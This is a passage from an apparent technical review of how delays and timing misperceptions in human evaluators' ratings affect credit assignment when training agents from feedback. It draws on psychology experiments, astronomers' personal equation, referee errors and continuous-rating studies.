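Response time also grows with the number of possible responses, roughly as the logarithm of that number when the responses are equally likely (Hick's law). An evaluator with a single "bad" button should therefore respond faster than one choosing from a seven-point scale, so a delay measured on one interface may not apply to the other.

The number of things an evaluator has to check may matter in a similar way. In *Investigating the effects of context, visual working memory, and inhibitory control in hybrid visual search*, people searched a scene for any of several memorized items. Response time rose linearly with the number of items on the screen but only logarithmically with the number in memory. *Mapping neural activity during naturalistic visual and memory search* found the same logarithmic rise for one, two and four memorized items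 in natural images. If rating criteria behave like memorized items, which these experiments did not test, adding faults to an evaluator's list would slow them less than adding items to the scene.

Two events in quick succession create another delay. In the standard experiment, a person makes a separate response to each of two signals. The shorter the gap between the signals, the slower the second response, while the first changes little. Psychologists call this slowing the *psychological refractory period* and usually explain it with a bottleneck: people can perceive the second signal while deciding about the first, but they can't yet decide about it. (In the attentional blink, by contrast, they fail to notice the second item at all.)

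Suppose an evaluator takes 0.1 seconds to perceive a fault, 0.3 to decide about it and 0.1 to press, so the press for a single fault comes after 0.5 seconds. If a second fault follows the first by 0.1 seconds, the evaluator can't start deciding about it until 0.4 seconds after the first fault. The second press comes at 0.8 seconds, 0.7 seconds after the second fault. With a gap of 0.3 seconds or more, the extra delay disappears. The delivery robot's wrong turn and its recovery are 0.8 seconds apart, so the bottleneck would matter there only if the evaluator took unusually long to decide about the turn.

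People react faster to a cue they anticipate. Grabenhorst, Maloney and colleagues (2021), in *Two sources of uncertainty independently modulate temporal expectancy*, had 24 people press a button as fast as possible after a "go" cue, collecting about 5,700 responses from each. They varied when the cue was likely to come and whether it came on 100, 80 or 60 percent of trials. People responded fastest at the moments when the cue was most likely. They were also faster and more consistent when it was certain to come, and this advantage grew the longer they had waited. The results held for both visual and auditory cues.

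This suggests that an evaluator's response latency will change as the agent learns. Early in training, faults are frequent and the evaluator expects them. As faults become rarer, responses to them should become slower and more variable. A delay distribution estimated from the first ten minutes might therefore underestimate delays in the last ten.

Prediction can also produce responses too early to be reactions. Researchers often exclude these from their analyses, but a training system can't do so as easily. Someone who has watched the robot turn the wrong way at the same junction five times may press "bad" 0.1 seconds after the sixth turn begins. A credit rule that assumes a minimum delay of 0.2 seconds would then assign all the blame to the robot's approach to the junction and none to the turn.

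Expectations affect both what people decide and how quickly they decide it. Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2011) had people and monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, and made one direction more likely than the other. The resulting bias grew as a decision went on, so expectations should influence slow judgments of subtle faults more than quick judgments of obvious ones.

Some other influences on response time are too small to matter much here. In *Phasic alerting in visual search tasks*, a warning cue reduced the average response time from 775 to 757 milliseconds. In *Exogeneous Spatial Cueing beyond the Near Periphery*, μ was 490 milliseconds when a cue had drawn attention to the wrong place and 451 when it had drawn it to the right one. For an agent that acts every 150 milliseconds, either difference is a fraction of a step, whereas the difficulty of the judgment can easily shift a response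 by several steps.

### Brain responses to errors

Electrodes on the scalp can detect a reaction before the hand moves. When a person makes an error or sees another agent make one, the average recording shows an *error-related potential*. According to Poole and Lee, it has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Averaged over 185 trials from one person, the peaks came at about 250 and 350 milliseconds. If the peaks come this early, much of the delay before a button press must occur after the brain has begun to respond to the error.

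Several research groups have used such signals to train agents. Their systems record brain activity, filter out noise and pass the result to a classifier that detects error responses. The learning algorithm then uses the classifier's output as a rating. Kim and colleagues called this approach "intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning", and Poole and Lee use *intrinsic feedback* for ratings taken from bodily signals in general. The person doesn't have to press anything, so the delay distribution no longer includes the time taken to choose and make a movement.

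A peak that is clear in an average over many trials is much harder to find in a single trial, where other brain activity overlaps with it. The classifier can also confuse error with surprise, because rare events of any kind produce a positive peak at about 300 milliseconds, and rarer events produce larger peaks. If the robot startles the evaluator by swinging back into the correct corridor, a poorly trained classifier could register the recovery as the mistake.

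Brain recordings also don't remove the time needed to decide. A slower signal over the top and back of the head, the *centroparietal positivity*, seems to track accumulating evidence. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* reports that this signal appeared whether people had to press a button or hold back, and that it built up again when they detected their own errors. In *Detecting changes in dynamic and complex acoustic environments*, people listened for changes in a continuous sound. The signal began to build before they pressed the button and rose more steeply for larger changes. A system that reads such a signal would still get information about subtle faults later than about obvious ones.

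Researchers dispute what the signal measures. *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* argues that a brain response to the stimulus can overlap with one tied to the key press, and that averaging them can produce a ramp that looks like accumulating evidence. The dispute makes it risky to infer a precise decision time from the ramp, but it doesn't affect the finding that larger changes bring faster responses.

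Recordings don't help when the evaluator doesn't notice the fault. According to the review *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, the centroparietal signal shrinks or disappears when people miss a faint target.

### From waiting for a signal to noticing a fault

Participants in these experiments know what to look for and roughly when it will appear. An evaluator often knows neither, and has to decide that something is wrong before choosing a response. Laboratory times are therefore best treated as lower limits on evaluators' reaction times, except where an evaluator can predict the fault.

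The numbers are least likely to transfer where the diffusion model's assumptions fail. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists the assumptions that evidence accumulates continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant, and the task is fast. An evaluator who sees the delivery robot turn right may have to remember its destination, recall the floor plan and consider whether the robot is avoiding an obstacle. This is a series of decisions, so the formula for a single decision is a poor guide to the total time. The parameters may also change over an hour of rating, as the evaluator gets tired or more confident.

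Measuring latency also requires a starting point. A flash has an obvious onset, but the onset of a slowly emerging event can be ambiguous, according to Radboud University's text. If a robot gradually drifts towards a wall, there may be no moment when the fault began, so an engineer has to define the onset before measuring any delay.

*Quantifying decision-making in dynamic, continuously evolving environments* comes closer to an evaluator's situation, because its participants judged a continuous stream of evidence instead of separate trials. They gave the most weight to recent evidence, which the paper models with *leaky* accumulation, where older evidence fades. It explains differences between environments by a change in the bound, the amount of accumulated evidence needed to trigger a response. The brain signal responded more strongly to fluctuations when large shifts in the evidence were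 rarer, so how often faults occur may affect what an evaluator reacts to.

Because of leakage, a mild fault may never trigger a press on its own, however long it lasts. If evidence arrives at a rate *v* and fades with a time constant *T*, the total levels off at *vT*. When the evaluator's bound is higher than that, a press occurs only if random variation pushes the total over the bound. The robot might drift towards the wall for twenty seconds without a rating, then wobble slightly and receive a "bad" half a second later. A credit rule with an accurate reaction-time distribution would put most of the blame on the wobble, although most of the evidence behind the press came from the drift.

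## Experiments on judging when events happened

One way to avoid the drifting robot problem would be to ask the evaluator when the fault occurred, instead of inferring the time from a key press. Astronomers relied on such judgments for decades, and their records show how much two careful observers can disagree.

### The personal equation

Eighteenth-century astronomers at Greenwich timed stars as they crossed five vertical wires in a telescope. The observer looked at a clock that beat once a second, then counted the beats by ear while watching the star. At each wire, the observer noted the star's distance from the wire on the last beat before the crossing and the first beat after, and used the two distances to estimate the fraction of a second. If the star was three units short of the wire on beat 14 and two units past it on beat 15, it crossed at 14.6 seconds.

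In 1796 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, who recorded stars crossing a telescope wire about 800 milliseconds later than Maskelyne did. Maskelyne believed the timing method was accurate to about 100 milliseconds, according to *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996). The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later compared several well-trained observers and found even larger differences between them. Astronomers came to call an observer's habitual error the *personal equation* and corrected for it.

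Psychologists have usually attributed the error to attention. An observer who attends mainly to the clock may perceive the star late, and one who attends mainly to the star may perceive the beat late. Mollon and Perkins put this effect at 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the time needed to switch attention between them at about 300 milliseconds. They conclude that neither the effect nor the switching time can fully explain the error, because Kinnebrook's readings were more scattered than Maskelyne's as well as later, and by the autumn of 1795 Kinnebrook was rounding most of them.

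Rounding to the nearest second can make a reading up to half a second early or late, so it adds scatter but no consistent delay. Mollon and Perkins suggest that the beat shifted in Kinnebrook's memory to the moment the star met the wire. They compare this to how listeners who hear a click during a spoken sentence tend to place it at the break between two clauses. An evaluator might similarly remember a scrape as happening when the robot changed direction, because that is a natural break. The evaluator would then have perceived the scrape at the right time but misremembered when it happened.

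### Attended and unattended events

*Prior entry* is the tendency to perceive an attended event as happening earlier than an unattended one. In *Attention and the Speed of Information Processing*, Weiß, Hilkenmeier and Scharlau (2013) tested whether attention speeds up perception of the attended event or a lack of attention slows down perception of the unattended one. Twenty students watched four empty clock faces. A moving hand appeared in each of two clocks, either at the same time or up to 272 milliseconds apart. On two thirds of the trials, the rim of one of these two clocks flashed shortly before its hand appeared. The students said which hand had appeared first, then set both hands to the positions where they had first seen them.

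The flash caused a 119-millisecond shift in the point at which the two hands seemed to appear simultaneously. The clock settings suggest that most of this shift came from slower perception of the unattended hand. People judged that the unattended hand appeared 145 milliseconds later than in trials without a flash, and the attended hand only 31 milliseconds earlier, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. If the same holds when people watch robots, an evaluator who is watching the front wheels may judge that a scrape at the rear happened more than a tenth of a second later than it did.

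The direction of a timing error depends on the task. In an experiment described by Weiß and colleagues, people watched several running clocks and reported the time on whichever one a cue picked out. Judging from their readings, attention took 140 milliseconds to reach the clock when the cue appeared beside it and 240 milliseconds when the cue appeared in the center of the screen. An evaluator who looks at the robot because of a beep may likewise see what it was doing slightly after the beep. But when people watch a single clock hand and wait for a sound, they usually report a position it reached before the sound.

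Prior entry is also much weaker when people direct their attention voluntarily, without a flash to draw it. Some experiments have found shifts of 11 to 17 milliseconds, and people judging close plays at first base in baseball videos showed no shift. Part of any measured shift could also come from how people answer, since those who are unsure may name the event they were attending to. Experimenters check for this by asking some people which event came first and others which came second. A habit of naming the attended event would shift the two groups' results in opposite directions, but in laboratory tests both groups have shown prior entry.

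An answer about timing doesn't directly measure when someone perceived an event. In *Differences in perceptual latency estimated from judgments of temporal order*, Linares and Holcombe (2014) used a sound and a visual stimulus and estimated how much sooner people perceived one than the other. They made separate estimates from judgments of order, simultaneity and duration, and the three disagreed. They infer that each kind of question introduces its own bias. An engineer who measures an evaluator's timing error with one kind of question therefore can't assume that the correction fits another.

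### Rapid streams and the attentional blink

The misbinding experiments by Zivony and Eimer show how often people pick the wrong moment in a fast sequence. A new colored character appeared every 100 milliseconds, and a circle marked the target. After each stream, the 20 participants chose the target's color and identity from a grid. They got both right on 48.2 percent of trials. On another 32.9 percent they combined one feature of the target with one from the character just before or after it, and on 8.4 percent they took both features from the same neighbor. In a second experiment the target was the first digit in a stream of letters, with no circle around it. People reported the digit that followed the target on 41.7 percent of trials, about as often as the target itself.

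Zivony and Eimer propose that detecting a possible target triggers a burst of attention lasting roughly 150 to 250 milliseconds, which strengthens whatever is in that place at the time. If the burst comes late, it strengthens both the color and the identity of the next character, which would explain why, when people get both features wrong, both tend to come from the same neighbor. Edward Vul and Anina Rich had argued that people sample color and identity independently and that attention does not join them, because they found almost no link between errors in the two. Zivony and Eimer also found only a weak link when they pooled all trials, but a much clearer one when they accounted for differences between people.

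People answered after the stream had ended, so these results don't settle whether they saw the wrong combination or remembered it wrongly. *Role of time in binding features in visual working memory* describes similar memory mistakes in studies of recall, where people swap items that were close together in time more often than items that were far apart.

In the *attentional blink*, people miss the second of two targets altogether. *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function* describes a typical version, in which a stream of digits contains two letters, each visible for 100 milliseconds. People usually report the first letter more than 85 percent of the time, but they can miss the second up to 60 percent more often. They miss it most when it comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the first, and the effect fades by about 500 milliseconds. People often do report a second letter that follows the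 first very closely.

Researchers agree that people miss the second target but disagree about whether they also perceive it late. *Temporal Selection is Suppressed, Delayed, and Diffused During the Attentional Blink* examined which neighboring items people reported by mistake and concluded that attention selects the second target later and less precisely. *Reconsidering Temporal Selection in the Attentional Blink* reanalyzed six data sets, found a problem in the earlier analyses and arrived at a much simpler account.

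The cause of the attentional blink is also disputed. *Temporal Limits of Selection and Memory Encoding* attributes it to a limit on selecting items, whereas the theories reviewed in *Content-Specific Working Memory Modulation of the Attentional Blink* attribute it to a bottleneck in storing them. If the limit is in storage, an evaluator might briefly register a second fault but fail to store it. Schiano Lomoriello, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The Time Course of Attention Engagement*, note that models still differ on when and why attention has to engage.

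Asking evaluators how sure they are probably wouldn't expose a late selection. In *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence*, Recht, Mamassian and de Gardelle (2019) had people rate their confidence in each of two targets. Confidence closely followed the probability of a response but didn't reflect delays in selecting the second target.

### Color, motion and position

People can also misjudge the timing of two features they see clearly. *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* describes the standard experiment. A pattern alternates between red and green while it, or a second pattern beside it, alternates between moving up and moving down. Participants say which color goes with which direction, and the experimenter varies the offset between the two changes. The results imply that people perceive color about 80 milliseconds before motion. If they perceived both equally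 fast, their pairings would be most consistent when the changes coincided. *Area V5* attributes the 80-millisecond figure to Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki and to several later experiments.

If each color and each direction lasts 250 milliseconds, an 80-millisecond lag pairs every direction with the wrong color for about a third of its duration. If each lasts three seconds, the mismatch falls below 3 percent. The effect should therefore matter when a warning light flickers while the robot maneuvers, but hardly at all when the light stays red for a whole turn.

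Zeki and others take the lag as evidence that separate parts of the visual brain finish processing at different times. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* raises a difficulty for this view. People appear to perceive color about 63 milliseconds before orientation, but recordings from macaque monkeys show that visual areas differ in response time by no more than 20 milliseconds. The pairing task may therefore measure something besides the speed of perception. Lo and Zeki (2014), in *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, also found lags between two kinds of motion that the same visual areas process, so differences between areas can't fully explain the lags.

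In the *flash-lag effect*, when something flashes beside a moving object, the object looks further along its path than it really is at that moment. Some researchers use this to explain wrong offside calls in soccer. A forward is offside if they are closer to the goal line than the second-last defender when a teammate passes the ball. The assistant referee must judge where two moving players were at the instant of a kick, much like judging what a robot was doing at a given moment. A forward sprinting at 8 meters per second covers 80 centimeters in 100 milliseconds, so a small timing error can decide the call.

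Assistant referees make many errors when judging offside. *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays* cites error rates of 26.2 percent at the 2002 World Cup and 17.5 percent in 165 English Premier League matches. If referees see the forward as farther ahead than he is, they should wrongly raise the flag more often than they wrongly keep it down. Most studies have found that pattern, but *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons* lists several that found the reverse, among top-class referees as well as laypeople.

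Even a surplus of wrong flags wouldn't prove the flash-lag account. A referee who looks from the passer to the forward needs time to move their eyes, and the forward may run into an offside position in that time. A referee who isn't level with the last defenders also sees the players' positions at a misleading angle. *Evaluating erroneous offside calls in soccer* limited the effect of viewing angle by analyzing 355 calls from a German first-division season in which the referee was never more than a meter out of line. But all 355 calls were raised flags, so they can't show whether wrong flags outnumber missed offsides.

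Experience also seems to matter. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* reviews an experiment in which five international and five national assistant referees judged 40 videos. The international referees were right 83.5 percent of the time and the national referees 74.5 percent, and only the national referees were biased towards wrongly calling offside. Ten people are too few to settle whether experience matters, but an illusion that affected everyone equally would have produced the same bias in both groups.

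### Intentional binding

Evaluators also act, and people misjudge the timing of their own actions. *Mine is Earlier than Yours* summarizes a task that Patrick Haggard and colleagues devised, in which people press a key that causes a tone and use a revolving clock hand to report when each occurred. People report the key press as later than they do when it causes no tone, and the tone as earlier than they do when it comes on its own, so the two seem closer together than they were. The pattern reversed when magnetic stimulation of the brain triggered the finger movement, so researchers called the effect *intentional binding* and used it to measure people's sense of being in control.

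That interpretation now has less support. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the early comparisons with involuntary movement used flawed methods, and that later experiments found similar binding without any intended action. It proposes that people infer a cause and therefore judge the two events to be closer in time. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding was no stronger when people could predict which result would follow a movement. This casts doubt on another explanation, that binding occurs because the brain predicts the movement's specific result.

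Attention may account for part of the effect. In *Distracted to a fault*, people judged a tone to have occurred 67 milliseconds earlier when an irrelevant color change came well before the tone than when it came well after. The shift in the perceived time of the action has also proved harder to reproduce than the shift in the perceived time of the result. *You do you* found a clear shift for the result but inconclusive evidence of one for the action.

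Binding also occurs, more weakly, when people only watch. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* found that both children and adults experienced a delay as shorter when an experimenter's action caused the second event than when the two events were unrelated. In *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements*, people in a brain scanner estimated the interval between a movement and its result at 542 milliseconds when they thought the movement was intentional and 560 when they didn't. The difference was significant only in a one-sided test, although an earlier run outside the scanner found a stronger effect.

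Binding could distort an evaluator's own account of when they pressed a key, but not the recorded time, which comes from the computer's clock. For example, someone who presses a stop button may remember the robot halting sooner after the press than it did, and so misjudge how quickly the button works.

Another bias could affect disputes over who acted first. ASU News' *Who really hit the ball out of bounds?* (2019) reports experiments in which people compared the timing of their own touch with that of an outside touch or a beep. They perceived the outside event about 50 milliseconds late, so they insisted they had moved first. A supervisor who grabs the controls just after a robot has begun to correct itself may sincerely believe that the robot hadn't started.

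### Timing errors and step length

Whether errors of this size matter depends on how long each time step lasts. If the target is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, and the error is shorter than a step, then the error divided by the step length is the chance that the error moves the target into a neighboring step. For longer errors, the same ratio is the average number of steps by which the evaluator misses. The table uses steps of 50 milliseconds, 150 milliseconds (as in Knox and Stone's car task), 200 milliseconds (as in the delivery robot), and three seconds.

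| Effect | Size | 50 ms steps | 150 ms steps | 200 ms steps | 3 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding for watched movements | 18 ms | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| Own touch seems first | 50 ms | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| Color before motion | 80 ms | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| Reporting the next item in a stream | 100 ms | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| Prior entry after a flash | 119 ms | 2.4 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.040 |
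| Kinnebrook's difference from Maskelyne | 800 ms | 16 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 0.27 |

A 100-millisecond error therefore lands two steps away from the correct one when steps last 50 milliseconds, but lands on the wrong step only once in 30 times when steps last three seconds. Apart from Kinnebrook's, no error in the table is large enough to make the delivery robot's wrong turn and its recovery, which are 0.8 seconds apart, seem to happen in reverse order. The smaller errors could reverse the apparent order of a scrape and the start of the robot's turn back, if the two happened within about a tenth of a second of each other.

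The attentional blink makes people miss an event rather than misjudge when it happened. At five steps a second, an evaluator would be most likely to miss a fault that came one or two steps after another. With three-second steps, the blink could affect only faults close to the boundary between two steps.

The effect of misperceived timing also depends on the type of feedback. When an evaluator presses a key as soon as they notice a fault, slow perception adds to their latency, and a measured delay distribution already includes it. A 100-millisecond shift that the distribution leaves out would misplace a quarter of the credit under TAMER's 0.4-second uniform window. When the evaluator names the moment or the action at fault, the feedback itself contains the misperception.

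None of these experiments had people judge how well an agent was behaving, so it is untested whether the effects would be as large in that task, or occur at all. Evaluators may make smaller errors with a slow robot, because it stays in view and they can use its movements to work out what must have come first. But evaluators also get less warning than people in an experiment, which could make their errors larger. Offside calls are the closest to the evaluator's task, and errors in those calls are common, but their cause is unclear.

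### Averaging and correcting the errors

Collecting more ratings reduces only the part of the error that varies randomly. Suppose an evaluator places events 80 milliseconds too late on average, with a random scatter of 300 milliseconds around that average. If *b* is the constant bias, σ the scatter and *n* the number of independent judgments of the same recurring event, the typical (root-mean-square) error of their average is

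√(*b*² + σ²/*n*)

For a single judgment, this comes to about 310 milliseconds. It falls to 93 with 40 judgments and to 81 with 1,000, so the extra 960 judgments reduce it by only 12 milliseconds. At five steps a second, the remaining bias would put the event in the next step about 40 percent of the time.

*Time Order as Psychological Bias* tested the same people repeatedly and found that each had a stable tendency to perceive certain events as earlier. Directing their attention reduced this tendency but didn't remove it. Averaging judgments across a mixed group may partly cancel these individual biases, but it won't cancel a lag that most people share, such as the one between color and motion.

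Agreement between evaluators is weak evidence that their timing is right, because they may share the same error. In *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations*, Rogers distinguished an observer's *relative* personal equation, the difference between their recorded time and another observer's, from the *absolute* one, the difference between their recorded time and the star's true crossing. If two evaluators are both 150 milliseconds late, their relative error is zero, but each has an absolute error of 150 milliseconds.

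Measuring the absolute error requires an event whose true time is known. The Pulfrich Effect's *Wolf (1865)* describes how an astronomer at the Paris Observatory used an artificial star that moved at a known speed. The observer pressed a telegraph key when the star seemed to reach the line, and the average error over 40 trials became that observer's correction. An engineer could similarly plant faults at known times in a robot's run and ask evaluators when each occurred. The planted faults would need to resemble real ones. The engineer would also have to repeat the test from time to time, because Rogers considered the personal equation one of the "most uncertain elements" in such measurements.

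## Ratings given while speech, video or text is still running

Emotion researchers often have people watch a filmed conversation and move a cursor to show, moment by moment, how the speaker seems to feel. The cursor trails the speaker by seconds, while TAMER's uniform window and COACH allow for delays of under a second. Mariooryad and Busso (2015), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, measured this lag in SEMAINE, a set of recordings for which evaluators had used a mouse to track qualities such as *activation* (calm to active) and *valence* (negative to positive).

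Mariooryad and Busso picked five moments when a speaker's expression clearly changed and looked for the matching movement in the traces of six evaluators. The average lag was 3.18 seconds for activation and 3.45 seconds for valence, and most lags fell between one and six seconds. For one moment, the valence lags ranged from 1.40 to 9.92 seconds. In five of the 60 cases, the evaluator showed no response.

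Correcting for each evaluator separately, as the astronomers did, would remove only part of this variation, because each evaluator's own lag also varied from event to event. The standard deviation of activation lags averaged 1.73 seconds when one evaluator responded to several events, compared with 1.30 seconds when several evaluators responded to the same event. But these figures come from only five events, and because all five were chosen for being clear, lags for subtler behavior may be longer.

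The median turn of speech in SEMAINE lasted 2.76 seconds. With a lag of about three seconds, the ratings recorded during a typical turn mostly concern what came before it.

### Estimating the lag

The standard way to estimate a lag is to slide one record along the other until they match best. If *x*(*t*) is some measured feature of the behavior and *y*(*t*) is the rating, *cross-correlation* calculates

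*r*(τ) = correlation between *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t* + τ)

for each shift τ and picks the shift with the highest value. If a speaker smiles at 10 and 40 seconds and the rating rises at 13 and 43, the best shift is three seconds.

Mariooryad and Busso instead used *mutual information*, which measures how much one signal reveals about another and can handle many features at once. They assumed the signals follow a joint normal distribution. With a single feature, the mutual information is then −½ log(1 − *r*²), so it peaks at the shift where the correlation *r* is strongest. Their features were 20 facial movements and three head angles. They tried every shift from 0 to 15 seconds in steps of 40 milliseconds and took the earliest peak.

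Across all the recordings, this method gave a delay of 5.44 seconds for activation and 4.08 seconds for valence. Estimates for individual evaluators' valence ratings ranged from 1.44 to 10.88 seconds. The evaluator with the 10.88-second estimate was also the slowest in the hand measurements, but with an average delay of only 5.31 seconds.

Mariooryad and Busso tested whether correcting the lag helped by training classifiers to predict emotional categories from the face or voice in 1,049 stretches of speech. Shifting the ratings improved accuracy by about 7 percent in relative terms on average, but not in every test. With facial features, a three-second shift raised accuracy from 55.8 to 63.1 percent for two categories that combined activation and valence, but lowered it from 60.4 to 59.1 percent for two categories of activation alone.

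A fixed shift of three seconds did about as well as the estimated lags, but this doesn't show that the lag is constant. The shift also changed the labels used to score the classifiers, so the gain means that shifted ratings fit the behavior better overall. Many individual ratings could still be seconds off.

Later work supports a variable lag. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) describes a neural network that learns the delays while learning to predict emotion from speech. The network needed at least 8 components with different delays for activation and 16 for valence, and delays beyond 7.5 seconds added nothing. Laughter needed shorter delays than other speech, which fits the diffusion model's prediction that people respond faster to obvious events.

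Researchers can also measure the lag directly. In *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022), annotators marked laughter as recordings played. Each session included six calibration clips in which the researchers had already timed the laughter precisely. They calculated each annotator's average delay on these clips and shifted that person's other labels by that amount. Because the correction uses one average per person, it doesn't account for how the delay varies from event to event.

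### Smoothing, anticipation and time-warping

A hand on a slider rarely jumps straight to a new value. Suppose an evaluator starts to respond after *d* = 1 second and then closes the remaining distance gradually, with a time constant of *T* = 2 seconds. If the quality of the material rises and falls smoothly with period *P*, the slider trails it by

*d* + (*P*/2π) arctan(2π*T*/*P*)

Cross-correlation gives a lag of 3.0 seconds when quality changes over a one-minute cycle and 2.1 seconds when the cycle lasts six seconds, even though the evaluator's habits are the same in both cases. In the six-second cycle, the slider's swings also shrink to 43 percent of their true size. An engineer who measured the lag on slow changes would correct the ratings of fast ones by almost a second too much.

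*Time-warping* allows the lag to vary. The algorithm stretches and compresses one record so that its moments pair up with those of the other in the same order, and picks the pairing with the smallest total difference. This can accommodate an evaluator who starts reacting more slowly halfway through. But it relies on recognizable peaks and dips, which smoothing flattens. If two similar faults occur close together and the evaluator notices only one, the algorithm may pair the dip in the ratings with the wrong fault.

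Some methods align evaluators only with each other, which leaves any lag they share uncorrected. Mariooryad and Busso tried adding this alignment before estimating the shared lag. They allowed a shift of at most one second between evaluators, although many evaluators differed by more in their own measurements.

Cross-correlation and time-warping can both give the wrong delay when evaluators anticipate events. If a video freezes every six seconds and the evaluator has learned to expect it, they may move the slider half a second early. The record then looks the same as if they had responded to the previous freeze 5.5 seconds late. A search that starts at a delay of zero, like Mariooryad and Busso's, can't find the true delay of −0.5 seconds. The same ambiguity arises with the agent that alternates between actions A and B, and irregular timing would help here too.

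Estimating a lag this way requires a feature that tracks what the evaluator is judging. Facial movements work reasonably well for emotion. Mariooryad and Busso also tried features of the voice, but dropped them because the curves were so weak and noisy. An engineer training a chatbot has no such feature for the quality of an answer, since quality is what the ratings are meant to measure, and would probably have to plant errors at known places.

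### Television picture quality

Engineers who test television systems have viewers move a slider to rate the picture as its quality changes. In Pinson and Wolf's *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, 20 viewers rated clips of eight or nine seconds joined into longer sequences. After a change from a poor scene to a very good one, viewers needed about six to eight seconds to move the slider to its proper position. During the first few seconds of a scene, a degraded version could score higher than the original because viewers were still moving the slider up when the original was shown.

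Pinson and Wolf also cite evidence that viewers are quick to criticize a drop in quality but slow to reward an improvement. If a delivery robot takes a wrong turn and then corrects itself, an evaluator might lower the slider after one second but take seven seconds to bring it back up, giving low ratings to about 35 time steps of mostly correct driving. No single time shift fixes this, because the shift that aligns the drop in ratings with the wrong turn is too short to align the recovery with the correction.

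*Continuous Assessment of Image Quality* reaches the more favorable conclusion that viewers follow changes in quality almost instantaneously. The researchers compared the slider with separate ratings of very short fragments from the same video, each played forwards and backwards. They typically recorded the slider's position only once a second, so lags much shorter than that would hardly have shown. The disagreement may also reflect the material, since Pinson and Wolf's lag of six to eight seconds followed a large jump in quality. A blurred picture is probably easier to judge than a speaker's mood, and the lag in rating it could well be shorter.

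A slider's position also depends on what the evaluator saw or heard earlier. Pinson and Wolf had two groups watch the same clips in different orders and found that the effect of earlier material on ratings disappeared after about 14 seconds. In a separate comparison of two experiments, ratings taken one to three seconds into a clip agreed poorly, while those taken after seven to nine seconds had correlations above 0.92. They conclude that viewers considered at most the last 9 to 15 seconds. Their instructions encouraged viewers to respond to rapid changes, so less alert evaluators might consider a longer period.

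Within that stretch, recent moments probably affect the rating most. In *Time-varying Image Quality*, Hamberg and de Ridder had people rate a three-minute video continuously and also give overall ratings to segments of 10 to 180 seconds. Their model links the two kinds of rating with weights that decay exponentially into the past. A low slider value is therefore better read as a judgment of the last several seconds than of a single frame, and crediting it to a narrow window would locate its cause too precisely.

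### Live subtitles

In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Javorský, Macháček and Bojar (2022) had 32 Czech speakers rate machine-translated Czech subtitles while watching or listening to German recordings. Participants rated by pressing one of four buttons, from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). The instructions suggested a press every 5 to 10 seconds or whenever their opinion changed.

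The subtitling program displayed 90 percent of words in final form within about three seconds of their translation and 99 percent within about seven. The judge's reaction time adds to this delay. The program also rewrote subtitles as it received more of a sentence, an effect called *flicker*, so a judge might object to a phrase that disappeared before they pressed the button. To identify what the judge was reacting to, an engineer would need a record of what was on the screen at each moment as well as the translator's final text.

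Different judges also rated different things. Javorský and colleagues asked the judges factual questions about each recording and compared their answers with the button each judge had pressed most often while the speaker was giving the relevant information. Among judges with advanced German, higher ratings were associated with correct answers. Among those with no German, there was no detectable link, and Javorský and colleagues suggest that these judges rated only readability and flicker. Two people could thus press "worst" at the same instant, one because of a mistranslation and the other because the text kept jumping, and more precise timing would not distinguish the two reasons.

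Live judges also took in much less than people who could go back. A single judge with unlimited access to the translated document answered 59 percent of the questions, compared with 33 percent for live subtitles with flicker and the preferred layout. The figure for full access rose to 81 percent when the researchers counted a question as answered if either of two judges got it right. They attribute the increase to lapses of attention, which live judges have less chance to make up for because they can't reread anything.

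None of this matters much when the aim is to compare whole systems. The organizers of a 2023 speech-translation competition used continuous ratings to score entire talks (*Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks*, 2024), and a few seconds' lag makes little difference to an average over several minutes. Macháček, Bojar and Dabre found in *MT Metrics Correlate with Human Ratings of Simultaneous Speech Translation* that such ratings agree well with standard automatic measures of translation quality. But a reliable average for a talk doesn't show which sentence a rater was reacting to with a particular press.

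### Streaming chatbot text

Most chatbots *stream* their answers, displaying the text as the model generates it. Video and speech reach everyone at the same pace, but a reader can fall far behind streamed text. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (Xiao and Yang, 2025) gives an average speed of about 60 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A careful reader might manage 5 tokens a second, or about 225 words a minute.

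Suppose a chatbot produces a 600-token answer at that speed, and the reader presses "bad" after 10 seconds. All 600 tokens are visible, but the reader has read only about 50. If they took one second to react, they were reacting to text near token 45. The table shows which text different rules would link to the rating.

| Rule | Text that receives the rating |
|---|---|
| Newest text | Token 600 |
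| TAMER's uniform window, 0.2 to 0.6 s before the press | Tokens 564–588 |
| Deep TAMER's window, 0.2 to 4 s before the press | Tokens 360–588 |
| Estimated reading position | Token 50 |
| Reading position one second before the press | Token 45 |

Every rule based on when the text appeared matches the rating to a passage that the reader hasn't reached. Ignoring reading position causes an error of 550 tokens, compared with only 5 for ignoring reaction time.

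A wider credit window doesn't solve the problem, because the delay grows as the reader goes on. Token *n* appears after *n*/60 seconds, but the reader reaches it after *n*/5 seconds. With a one-second reaction, the time between its appearance and the press is

*n*(1/5 − 1/60) + 1 seconds

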